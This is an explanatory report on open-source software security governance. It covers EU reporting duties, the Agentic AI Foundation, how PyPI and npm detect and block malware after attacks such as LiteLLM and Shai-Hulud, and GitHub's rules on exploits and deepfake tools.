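Manufacturers had to start reporting on September 11, 2026, but stewards don't have to until December 11, 2027, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency. Stewards' other duties also start then. Both will have the same deadlines. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix if it concerns a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notice if it concerns an incident.

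Penalties differ much more between manufacturers and stewards. A manufacturer that breaks the main security or reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024). Stewards pay no administrative fines for any breach, and a recital adds that member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. The first published text did not exempt stewards from the highest band of fines, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to cover it. A steward can still be ordered to correct its failings, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*.

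The exemption makes sense for a charity that gives software away, since the threat of a large fine might lead it to stop helping. Projects without a steward should also benefit, because manufacturers must report flaws they find in open-source components to the maintainers and share any fixes they write. But the act is about security flaws in products, so the makers of a deepfake program could meet every requirement while other people used it for abuse.

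### What the Agentic AI Foundation owns

On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body for AI agents. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* describes its three founding projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a framework for building agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a text file format for giving coding agents instructions about a particular project.

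The foundation has money and powerful members. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined the three contributors in the top tier, according to InfoQ (2025). It's FOSS reports that the foundation also had 18 members paying $200,000 each and 23 paying $10,000 each at launch. Those fees total about $3.8 million, not counting the top tier's.

These assets give the foundation little power over a harmful agent. It could add a safety check to MCP, but a developer could write a version without the check. Anyone can fork goose, and an agent can ignore an AGENTS.md file. The operator of MJ Rathbun could shut that agent down, and the companies whose models it used could have cut off the account if they had identified it. A foundation that owns a protocol has no comparable way to stop an agent. The MCP project runs a public registry of tools, and its maintainers can remove a listing,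 but an agent can still connect to an unlisted tool.

The foundation mainly influences defaults. Developers want their agents to work with other companies' tools, so most will probably follow the standard, including any safety features in it. That could prevent many accidents by careful developers, but it would do little to stop an operator who wants to cause harm.

### Should a foundation judge what software is for?

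Foundations have many rules about how contributors behave but few about what people do with the software. Under OpenSSF's code of conduct, which is typical, community leaders can reject code that breaches it or ban a person for harassment. The rules apply in the project's own spaces and to people who officially represent it elsewhere, so a stranger who uses the finished program to stalk someone doesn't break them.

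Foundations have good reasons for this restraint. Rival companies share work through a foundation because they trust that none of them can turn the foundation against the others, and Zemlin has called the Linux Foundation a "neutral home" for the agent projects. If a foundation banned one lawful use, members and governments would press it to ban others. The Linux Foundation has acknowledged that sanctions alone may change how people see open source's neutrality. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since a foundation can't see who runs its software and has no authority over forks.

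People harmed by a lawful tool usually have nobody at the foundation to complain to. Several of the companies that fund the Agentic AI Foundation sell agents or the models that run them, so they have an interest in how strict its rules are. A foundation can still have some effect without controlling forks, because a fork doesn't inherit the original's name, money or staff. GitHub's login wall led the deepfake project to adopt a code of conduct, which suggests that even a partial loss of services can change how a project behaves.

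Restraint is easier to defend for the Linux kernel or MCP, where almost all uses are ordinary and the foundation cannot separate out the harmful ones, than for a program used mainly for abuse. A foundation could decline to take on such a program without policing anyone's users. Apache's Incubator already screens new projects for their licences and how their communities run themselves, but not for the harm their software might do.

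## How do package registries find and remove malware, and do safer defaults work better?

Foundations rarely judge what software is for, but the Python Software Foundation has to act against malware on PyPI. A registry can remove malware once someone finds it, or it can change how publishing and installing work so that fewer attacks succeed. Registries now remove malware fairly quickly, but people can download a popular package tens of thousands of times in an hour. In 2026 PyPI and npm both tightened their rules and defaults, and later attacks on npm give some evidence of how well npm's changes work.

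### How PyPI quarantines a project

Before August 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly dealt with malicious projects by deleting them and usually banning reuse of their names. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* describes deletion as practically irrevocable. Deleting a legitimate project by mistake destroyed its history and broke software that depended on it. Administrators also had little time to investigate. PyPI had one full-time security employee, and its administrators often worked on reports at night or on holidays, from their phones.

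Quarantine lets PyPI administrators block a project before they investigate it. When an administrator quarantines a project, PyPI removes it from the index that installers read, so pip, Python's standard installer, can't install it. The owner can't change the project during this time, but the owner and security researchers can see its status. The administrator then either deletes the project or clears it, which makes it installable again. In rare cases a cleared project goes back into quarantine. PyPI already let owners "yank" a faulty release, but yanking is much weaker because installers can still fetch the release.

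Any logged-in user can report a PyPI project through a form on the project's page. Security researchers whom PyPI trusts (called Observers) can also send reports directly from their own tools. According to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024), 498 reports came through the form and 403 through the researchers' channel over several months of 2024. Three of the 76 reporters had sent more than 200 reports each, so PyPI relied heavily on them.

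In late 2024 PyPI was planning to quarantine projects automatically once it received enough credible reports. One proposal required reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user. Requiring at least one Observer would stop someone from taking down a rival's project with a few fake accounts. By March 2026 PyPI had an automatic system that gave extra weight to reports from trusted researchers.

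Administrators can quarantine a project on weaker evidence than they would need to delete it, because quarantine is reversible. Let p be the probability that a reported project is malicious, H the harm from leaving malware online during an investigation, and C the harm from acting against an honest project. Acting is better when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H). For example, if a wrongful deletion does nine times as much harm as leaving malware online, administrators should wait until they are more than 90 percent sure before deleting. If a wrongful quarantine does a ninth as much harm as leaving malware online, they can quarantine once they are more than 10 percent sure.

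By December 2024 the administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. Even that project had broken PyPI's rules by disguising its code, which its owner corrected after the administrators contacted them. With so few mistakes, the administrators were probably still acting only when they were nearly certain, and could have quarantined projects sooner. Some mistakes may not have been counted, though, because an honest owner might not have contested a deletion.

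PyPI first built quarantine to cover a whole project rather than a single release. This hardly matters for a new malicious package, which usually has only one release. But when an attacker takes over an established project, quarantining the whole project also blocks its older, safe releases. PyPI's developers accepted this because such takeovers were rare.

In 2025 PyPI handled 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. That is fast for a team that, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, still had only one full-time safety employee in 2026, helped by volunteers and outside reporters. The share handled within a day had hardly changed since 2023–24, when it was already above 90 percent. These times are measured from when somebody reports the malware, so they leave out the time before anyone notices it.

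### What happened to LiteLLM and Telnyx

In March 2026 attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use AI models from many companies. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated builds. The developers had referred to Trivy by a label that could later point to different code, so their build system ran the attackers' version. Running it exposed a token, a kind of password for programs, that let the attackers publish on PyPI as LiteLLM. The malicious releases stole credentials from computers that installed them.

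According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report of the malware arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then the malicious releases had been downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. At that average rate, about 62,000 of the downloads happened before the first report, so even an instant response to it would have prevented only about half of them.

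The same figures give an estimate of what share of installs automatically fetch the newest version. Many developers pin their dependencies by telling the installer exactly which version to use, and installs pinned to an older version would not have fetched the malware. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, and PyPI used a figure of 1,700. At that rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46 percent of that. The low and high traffic figures give 53 and 39 percent, so PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installs were unpinned is reasonable.

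The calculation assumes average traffic during the attack. It also doesn't show how many computers the malware infected, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and security scanners download packages to examine them. Still, a large share of LiteLLM's users were clearly running new code before anybody had time to look at it.

The same weakness in how a project used Trivy led to an attack on Telnyx, a Python library for a telecommunications service. This time trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine, but the response took longer than it had for LiteLLM. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later, for a total of 3 hours and 42 minutes. Automatic quarantine doesn't have to wait for an administrator, but it still needs enough reports. LiteLLM drew 13 user reports, and a less popular package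 will probably take longer to attract attention.

A campaign on npm called MALFEX lasted much longer. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023 and that the campaign was still delivering malware in October 2026. The packages had 40,000 downloads in a little over three years, a number that the malicious LiteLLM releases reached in about 51 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that public security advisories did not cover all the threats. Many tools use these advisories to warn developers about packages they already have, so a missing advisory can leave victims unaware even after the registry deletes the malware.

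### Making it harder to publish as someone else

The LiteLLM attackers needed only a stolen credential. Registries have tried to make such credentials less useful. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes to use two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a thief can't log in with the password alone. A convincing fake login page can still collect both the password and the code. Physical security keys prevent this because they check the website's real address. By the end of 2025, more than 52 percent of PyPI's active users had a second factor that resists phishing.

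Stolen logins remain a serious problem on npm. In September 2025 an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. The packages together had more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* (2026), and the malicious versions stayed online for about two hours. GitHub, which owns npm, now makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, as described in its *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026). The delay gives the real owner time to notice the change and recover the account.

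Two-factor login does not protect a token, because a build system that publishes automatically can't enter a code. npm offered tokens designed to skip the second factor. Anyone who stole one could add a new maintainer or create more tokens, until GitHub blocked both actions in the summer of 2026, as described in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). These tokens can still publish packages directly, but GitHub plans to stop that in January 2027.

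Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated build may publish the package. When that build runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement and issues a credential that expires soon. An attacker who later breaks into a developer's laptop finds no PyPI token to steal. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for more than 20 percent of that year's uploads. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after they were attacked.

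The blogger Robert objects that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, so the security of many packages depends on a few companies. Trusted publishing also doesn't protect against an attacker who can change the repository, because they can start a trusted build of malicious code and the registry will accept it.

npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026 to deal with this. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains, a new release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it, and nobody can install it before then. The approval requires two-factor authentication, so control of the build system alone isn't enough. GitHub had called this a feature that developers had wanted for years in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). But projects have to choose to use it, and it costs a maintainer some time at every release.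 It also works only if the maintainer notices that something is wrong and doesn't approve releases out of habit.

### What an installer runs and what a release contains

For years, npm automatically ran scripts from every package it installed, including packages the developer had never heard of that were installed only because other packages depended on them. Some packages need these scripts to compile code or download a program, but the scripts also let malware run immediately, even if the developer never uses the package. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run during installation. Gooding works for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, but registries and independent researchers describe many of the same attacks in the same way.

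npm version 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs these scripts unless the developer approves them. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it also refuses by default to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. The new version closes a less obvious route too. npm used to compile a package automatically if it contained a file called binding.gyp, and attackers had started to use this file to run code without an install script. Scanners that looked only for install scripts missed it.

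This protection breaks some programs. npm skips an unapproved script with a warning and reports that the installation succeeded, but the program may fail later because part of it was never compiled. This affects widely used packages such as sharp, which processes images, and bcrypt, which protects stored passwords. A developer can review the scripts and approve those that seem safe, but npm's approval tool shows only the command that each script runs, not what the command does. Someone who wants a broken program to work may well approve everything. Malware can also run when the developer starts the program instead of during installation, and npm 12 does nothing to stop that.

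PyPI made a smaller change on July 8, 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. A Python release can contain several files, often for different operating systems or versions of Python, and maintainers used to be able to add files years after the release came out. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old release that people trusted. Pinning the version number would not always have protected users, because adding a file didn't change it.

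According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), nobody is known to have exploited this weakness. Developers first discussed a limit in January 2024, but the discussion stalled because some projects added files to old releases when a new version of Python came out. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI checked how common this was. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 (about 0.4 percent) had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead. The check covered only one reason for adding files late, so the rule probably affects somewhat more projects. It still prevents a serious attack while disrupting few projects, though it can't yet have reduced the number of known attacks.

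### Would a three-day wait have helped?

A cooldown gives other people time to find malware in a new release before it reaches the user. On July 14, 2026, GitHub turned on a three-day cooldown by default in Dependabot, a tool that watches a project's dependencies and opens pull requests to update them. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that security updates are exempt because waiting to install a fix would leave users exposed to a known flaw.

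The default matters because few projects had chosen a cooldown for themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found only 135 adopters, or about 9 percent, although the option had been available for ten months by the end of the study. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with an identifiable motive. Many adopters were responding to a warning from a tool that checks code for security problems. Among the configurations that set a general delay, 64 percent used seven days.

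A cooldown protects a user if someone gets a malicious release removed before the waiting period ends. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM malware after 2 hours and 32 minutes, so a three-day cooldown would have protected users. The first backdoored version of xz had been out for 34 days when Freund reported it, so neither a three-day nor a seven-day cooldown would have blocked it. xz reached most users through Linux distributions rather than a package registry, but any installer would have had the same timing problem.

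GitHub chose a three-day cooldown after reviewing 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026. It concluded that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived ones. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have stopped the attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript package. People discovered the malicious versions after about three hours. This evidence probably overstates the benefit, because widely reported attacks mostly involve popular packages, where someone is likely to notice malware quickly, and because it leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. A three-day cooldown would not have stopped most of the MALFEX campaign.

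Developers can also easily bypass a cooldown by accident. Dependabot's setting affects only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who types an install command can still get a release that is five minutes old. PyPI therefore recommends setting a cooldown in the installer itself, for every project on the computer. Willison (2026) lists several installers that added support between October 2025 and April 2026, including pip, npm and uv. Most leave it off by default, but pnpm, an alternative to npm, now waits 24 hours unless the user changes the setting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation wants every installer to support the same kind of global setting, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

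### Does someone else have to install it first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that cooldowns protect careful users at the expense of careless ones. If people find malware because it harms someone, a user who waits three days is relying on others to become victims first. The approach would also fail if everyone waited, because they would all install the malware on the third day.

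William Woodruff, whose November 2025 post helped to popularise cooldowns, replied in a Lobsters discussion of Paterson's essay. He accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding but thinks users mostly free-ride on security companies, not on each other. These companies scan new packages because finding malware first is good publicity. Woodruff points out that scanning companies discovered the LiteLLM attack without depending on its victims. Someone made much the same reply in a discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*.

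Woodruff's reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise from the package itself. Scanning companies would still examine new releases if every ordinary user waited, and they would have three days instead of a few minutes. But his reply doesn't cover malware that looks harmless until it runs under particular conditions. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was using the software, and if everyone had waited another month, he might have found it a month later. Datadog also expects patient attackers to delay harmful behaviour until the cooldown is over. This would slow their attacks and give scanners more time, but some would probably succeed.

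Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Debian similarly makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution. This upload queue would protect users who have never heard of cooldowns, and the registry could notify maintainers that a release was waiting. With such a notice, LiteLLM's developers could have stopped a release they hadn't made.

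The main difficulty is deciding which releases may skip the queue, because an urgent security fix can't wait several days. PyPI received 3.9 million new files in 2025, or more than 10,000 a day. If publishers asked to skip the queue for only 1 percent of those files, PyPI's one full-time safety employee and a few volunteers would have over 100 requests to check every day. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review, which could pay for more staff. That might work for companies, but unpaid maintainers also have to publish urgent fixes.

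### npm's new scanner

npm now has a very short upload queue. In *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), GitHub announced on July 28 that it would scan each new release before anyone could install it. This normally takes about five minutes, though it can take 15 or more. npm then publishes the release, holds it for a person to review or blocks it, and a publisher whose release is blocked may be able to appeal.

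Scanners can mistake legitimate security tools for malware. npm asks maintainers of these tools to declare that a package is dual-use and to include a file explaining what it does and why. They must also publish it with two-factor authentication and keep the declaration in later versions. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that attackers will never make such a declaration, so the extra work falls on honest researchers. This is true, but the declaration can still be useful if it helps npm's staff avoid blocking honest packages. Making it permanent is harder to justify, because maintainers can't withdraw it even after removing the risky feature.

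OpenSourceMalware also points out that npm was already scanning every release before this announcement. In April 2026 a GitHub engineer wrote that the scanner found hundreds of malicious packages a day and that a person confirmed each finding before npm acted. He said that wrongly flagging even 1 percent of releases would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers daily. GitHub promises that the new system will make most decisions within minutes, so it has probably automated at least some of the blocking. Uncertain cases can still go to a person, so this is less of a contradiction than OpenSourceMalware suggests. But GitHub has not published how much malware the scanner catches or how often it blocks honest packages.

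### Shai-Hulud as a test of npm's defences

The Shai-Hulud worm is the best available test because it exploits several weaknesses that npm has been trying to fix. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, it adds itself to the developer's packages and publishes new versions. Other developers install these, and the process repeats. The first two waves, in September and November 2025, compromised more than 1,000 npm packages. In May 2026, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions in a single hour.

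A new variant called ChainDrop appeared on August 4, 2026, four weeks after npm 12 came out and one week after GitHub announced the new scanner. It began with keyv, a popular package for storing data. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to the repository and immediately published a release. The Russian-language article *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages.

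The attackers used keyv's trusted publishing system. The malicious releases had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because GitHub's build service had built the releases from keyv's repository. Trusted publishing protected the project against a stolen npm token but not against someone who controlled the source code. Staged publishing, which requires an extra approval, could have stopped the first release if the attackers did not also control the maintainer's npm login, but the project evidently did not require it.

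ChainDrop ran from an install script, which npm 12 would have skipped by default. It probably spread because many developers and build systems were still running older versions, so its spread doesn't show that the new default fails when people use it. npm normally comes with Node.js, and Gooding reported in July that the npm team was still hoping to get version 12 into existing Node.js releases. A safer default in a new version does little until people upgrade. Nobody knows how much further ChainDrop would have spread without npm 12.

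In September, the scanner did badly at recognising a known file, which is easier than detecting a new kind of attack. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that researchers at Aikido Security found the worm in four new npm releases, 111 days after its previous appearance. The harmful file was identical to one from the May attack, and security companies had published its digital fingerprint months earlier. OpenSourceMalware had been sceptical of the new scanner but had expected it to catch exact copies of known Shai-Hulud code.

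PyPI largely escaped these waves. When Shai-Hulud spread through npm in 2025, PyPI found some of its users' tokens among the stolen credentials, revoked them, and saw no evidence of misuse. The worm was designed to spread through npm, so this doesn't prove that PyPI's defences were better. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx a few months later showed that stolen PyPI tokens could be just as dangerous.

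### Is there less malware on PyPI?

*Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down 43 percent from 1,575 in 2024. The company's total for all the registries it studied rose by 73 percent to more than 10,000, with npm accounting for 90 percent. These counts alone don't show that PyPI's controls worked and npm's didn't.

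The timing only weakly supports this. PyPI had required two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, so the rule was in force during both years. Trusted publishing and two-factor authentication also protect existing projects from impostors, whereas most malware on PyPI comes in new packages that attackers publish from their own accounts. Quarantine is a more plausible explanation, because it began in August 2024 and shortened the time an attacker could expect a malicious package to stay online. But attackers may have moved to npm because it offered more victims.

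A few large campaigns can also change the totals substantially. PyPI received about 500 reports from one campaign in March 2024 and another 500 from a second in June. The absence of two such campaigns could explain much of the fall of 684 packages in 2025, although reports are not the same as packages. In August 2026, ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) described a single npm campaign with nearly 800 packages, almost as many as ReversingLabs found on PyPI in all of 2025.

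The 2026 figures don't clearly show that the improvement continued. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports to PyPI since the previous year's conference, compared with more than 2,000 in calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap, and several people may report the same package. PyPI was also growing faster, from an average of about 356 new projects a day in 2025 to more than 900 a day by the time of Larson's talk. Reports therefore grew more slowly than new projects, which could mean that a smaller share was malicious or that reporters couldn't keep up.

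Counts for npm vary even more. GitHub's database added more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, slightly more than the 6,200 added the year before. ReversingLabs's figures imply about 9,000 malicious npm packages in 2025, while the GitHub engineer's "hundreds" a day would mean tens of thousands a year. Most of npm's strongest controls arrived in mid-2026, too late for these figures to measure their effect.

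Larson also found that attackers were moving from publishing misspelled copies of popular packages to compromising the popular packages themselves. This makes the number of malicious packages a poor measure of harm, because a fake package that nobody installs counts the same as a compromised package like LiteLLM, which had 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours.

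## Where do code hosts draw the line on exploits and attack tools?

GitHub tries to keep malware off npm, but its own site hosts exploits, password crackers and real malware samples because security defenders study them and use them to test their own systems. GitHub's rule for such code depends mainly on whether someone is using the site to carry out an attack. Its rule for deepfake tools depends on what a project is designed and promoted for.

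### The Exchange exploit that GitHub removed

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and released fixes. Other groups soon began exploiting them too. Within about a week, attackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*. On March 10, an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept exploit code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours.

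A GitHub spokesperson told reporters that the code broke a rule against "active" exploits, because attackers were already using the flaw. Many researchers suspected another motive, since Microsoft owns GitHub and the code attacked a Microsoft product. Other experts pointed out that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' software, SecurityWeek reported.

The more serious dispute was over whether publishing the exploit helped defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can push organisations to install a fix. Others replied that some small organisations can't install fixes quickly, and Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary urged researchers to publish advice on defence but not the exploit (CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* covers both sides). In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility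 to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable complained that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code while attackers kept breaking into servers.

Jang was less upset than his defenders. He told Vice that it was "ok" to take the code down and that the code needed some changes before it would work. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) noted that copies stayed up on GitLab, a rival code host. Anyone able to repair the code could probably have found it there, so the removal is unlikely to have stopped many capable attackers.

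### How researchers changed the draft rule

On April 29, 2021, GitHub proposed a new rule and asked for comments until June 1. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, by GitHub's chief security officer (Hanley, 2021), sought to separate actively harmful content from "at-rest" code that supports research. The existing rule banned anything that contained "active malware or exploits". Read literally, this covered Metasploit, a large collection of exploits that companies use to test their own networks, but GitHub had never enforced it that way.

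GitHub's draft banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". GitHub meant the ban to be narrower than the old rule, but most commenters thought it was broader, partly because they now expected GitHub to enforce it. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* pointed out that GitHub was also asking for the power to restrict legitimate research code if attackers were abusing it.

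Robert Graham of Errata Security wrote that hackers' tools already downloaded his code automatically, so he would technically be breaking the new rule. Jason Lang of TrustedSec asked who would decide what counted as harm, since one person might object to a single proof of concept and another to all of Metasploit. Other commenters, in the public thread opened by the GitHub employee vollmera (2021), worried about a request to list a security contact, because a researcher who publishes anonymously in case a company might sue can't safely do that. One person asked whether removing a public exploit had ever been shown to slow its spread, but nobody in the thread produced any data.

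Hanley conceded within a day or so that the attempt at clarity "has fallen short", SC Media reported. GitHub revised the text twice and adopted it on June 4. According to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, the main changes were that it explicitly welcomed dual-use security tools, defined the kinds of harm it meant, made the security contact optional and promised an appeal. One commenter had suggested that GitHub slow downloads of files that malware was fetching, or require a login for them. The final policy made a login requirement the usual restriction.

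Several of the critics said they were satisfied. Tenable called the revision a good start but wanted GitHub to give up all power to restrict dual-use content. During the discussion, another commenter had asked whether publishing a complete, working exploit for an unfixed flaw would count as research or as support for an attack. A commenter who stressed that he did not speak for GitHub thought the policy would treat it as research unless the publisher was taking part in an attack. The adopted text does not mention whether a fix exists.

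### What the policy allows now

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid malware and exploits only when three conditions hold. The content must directly support an unlawful attack or malware campaign. The attack or campaign must be causing technical harm, which means overuse of computing resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or loss of data. The content must also have had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". A repository that serves malicious programs to victims' computers would meet all three conditions. Metasploit would fail the third, even if hundreds of criminals were using it, because it had lawful uses before they abused it.

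GitHub can still act against dual-use content, but only in rare cases of "very widespread abuse" in which attackers use its site to deliver exploits or malware. Under GitHub's guidance, staff contact the owner where possible and usually put the content behind a login. They disable or remove it only as a last resort, such as when it is in a gist (a short snippet hosted outside a repository), where GitHub can't require a login. Restrictions are temporary where feasible and don't extend to every copy on the site. The owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends that owners label harmful material clearly and give a contact address so that people can take complaints to them first.

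Requiring a login makes sense for this purpose. Malware on a victim's computer can automatically fetch a public file, but it can't easily fetch one that requires an account. Researchers only have to sign in. A login does very little to stop someone from downloading the tool to use later, but the policy isn't meant to prevent that.

GitHub's current policy would probably have required it to leave Jang's code up. Attackers were exploiting the flaw, but nothing in the reports suggests that they were using GitHub to deliver his copy. The removal of the Shai-Hulud worm's source code in May 2026 is easier to justify because the code was published under the name of the group behind the attacks, so publishing it could plausibly count as part of the campaign. However, GitHub keeps "full discretion" over enforcement, so the policy doesn't guarantee either result.

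GitHub's moderation tools also limit how precisely it can act. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), written by three GitHub employees, explains that moderators can't edit or hide a single file and have to act on the whole repository. They can leave a repository out of recommendations, require a login, add a warning, block it in one country or disable it everywhere. When Freund reported the xz backdoor in March 2024, GitHub disabled the project's content and blocked both maintainers. That stopped people from downloading the backdoor, but it also hindered researchers trying to work out what it did. GitHub soon unblocked Lasse Collin, the honest maintainer, and let him decide when to restore the original code.

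In practice, GitHub hides some users' accounts without warning. Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* describes three people whose accounts were hidden while they were sharing material for online investigations. One of them, Roelof Temmingh, was adding links to a list of research tools when his profile disappeared from public view, though he could still log in and edit it. That fits what Tucker and colleagues call flagging, which GitHub mostly uses against spam and partly automates. If Temmingh was flagged, the cause was probably a spam filter rather than GitHub's policy on dual-use content.

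### Why npm is stricter

At the end of its exploit policy, GitHub says it considers npm a place for installing and running code, "and not for research". A researcher who wants an exploit from GitHub has to find the repository, read what it is and choose to run it, whereas an npm user may install hundreds of packages with one command and never see most of their names. A clear warning in the README (the introductory text on a project's page) therefore protects people on GitHub but does almost nothing on npm, where the person installing the package doesn't read it.

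During the consultation, someone asked about researchers who publish harmless packages under misleading names to see which companies install them by mistake. GitHub replied that it removes such packages to protect users, and that researchers shouldn't expect them to stay up for long. It also said it would soon add npm to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. GitHub's stance on npm has since softened slightly, as the system introduced in July 2026 allows attack tools whose publishers declare them as dual-use.

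### A different test for deepfake tools

GitHub acted against tools for sexual deepfakes before it had a rule about them. In 2019 it used its ban on obscene content to remove copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes (Daily Dot's *GitHub bans DeepNude apps*). By then copies were already spreading elsewhere.

In April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* called for a ban on projects built to use synthetic media for non-consensual intimate images or disinformation, and on projects that encouraged or suggested such uses. GitHub presented this as the same approach it took to malware, and both rules aim to keep research and general-purpose tools available. But the malware rule applies only when an attack is under way, while the deepfake rule can apply to a program that nobody has used yet.

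In the discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, commenters asked whether the policy would ban Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator that many people use to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee answered that general-purpose tools were exempt, as were, generally, models with safeguards removed for research. A commenter who had asked about Stable Diffusion thought this would make the rule largely ineffective. GitHub replied that banning tools built specifically for abuse would still make them much less available to a mass audience. That is plausible for people who want a one-click program, but the ban would not hinder anyone willing to set up Stable Diffusion.

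The rule took effect on May 21, 2024, with the proposed wording unchanged. In October 2025 GitHub moved it into a separate policy, a change that the employee jessephus (2025) had opened for comment the month before. GitHub's current version covers large language models as well as media tools. It adds violent extremist propaganda and sexual material involving minors to the list of forbidden purposes, and removes disinformation. Moderators look at how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of help its maintainers give users.

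### DeepFaceLab under both tests

DeepFaceLab is a face-swapping program that describes itself as the leading software for creating deepfakes. Film-makers and YouTube channels use it, and so do people who put women's faces into pornography. GitHub would have no reason to act under its exploit policy, because someone who makes a fake sexual video on his own computer isn't causing downtime or data loss and doesn't need GitHub after downloading the program. Even if GitHub added sexual abuse to its list of harms, it would act only against a campaign that used its site to deliver the program, and would at most put that copy behind a login for a while.

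GitHub did act under the deepfake rule, because of the project's links. Its developer, iperov, wrote in the consultation thread that GitHub would remove the repository in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company wanted the project to stay public with a few changes, and offered more time. The developer later wrote that GitHub's support staff had told him to remove links to mrdeepfakes.com, a large site for sexual deepfakes. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum.

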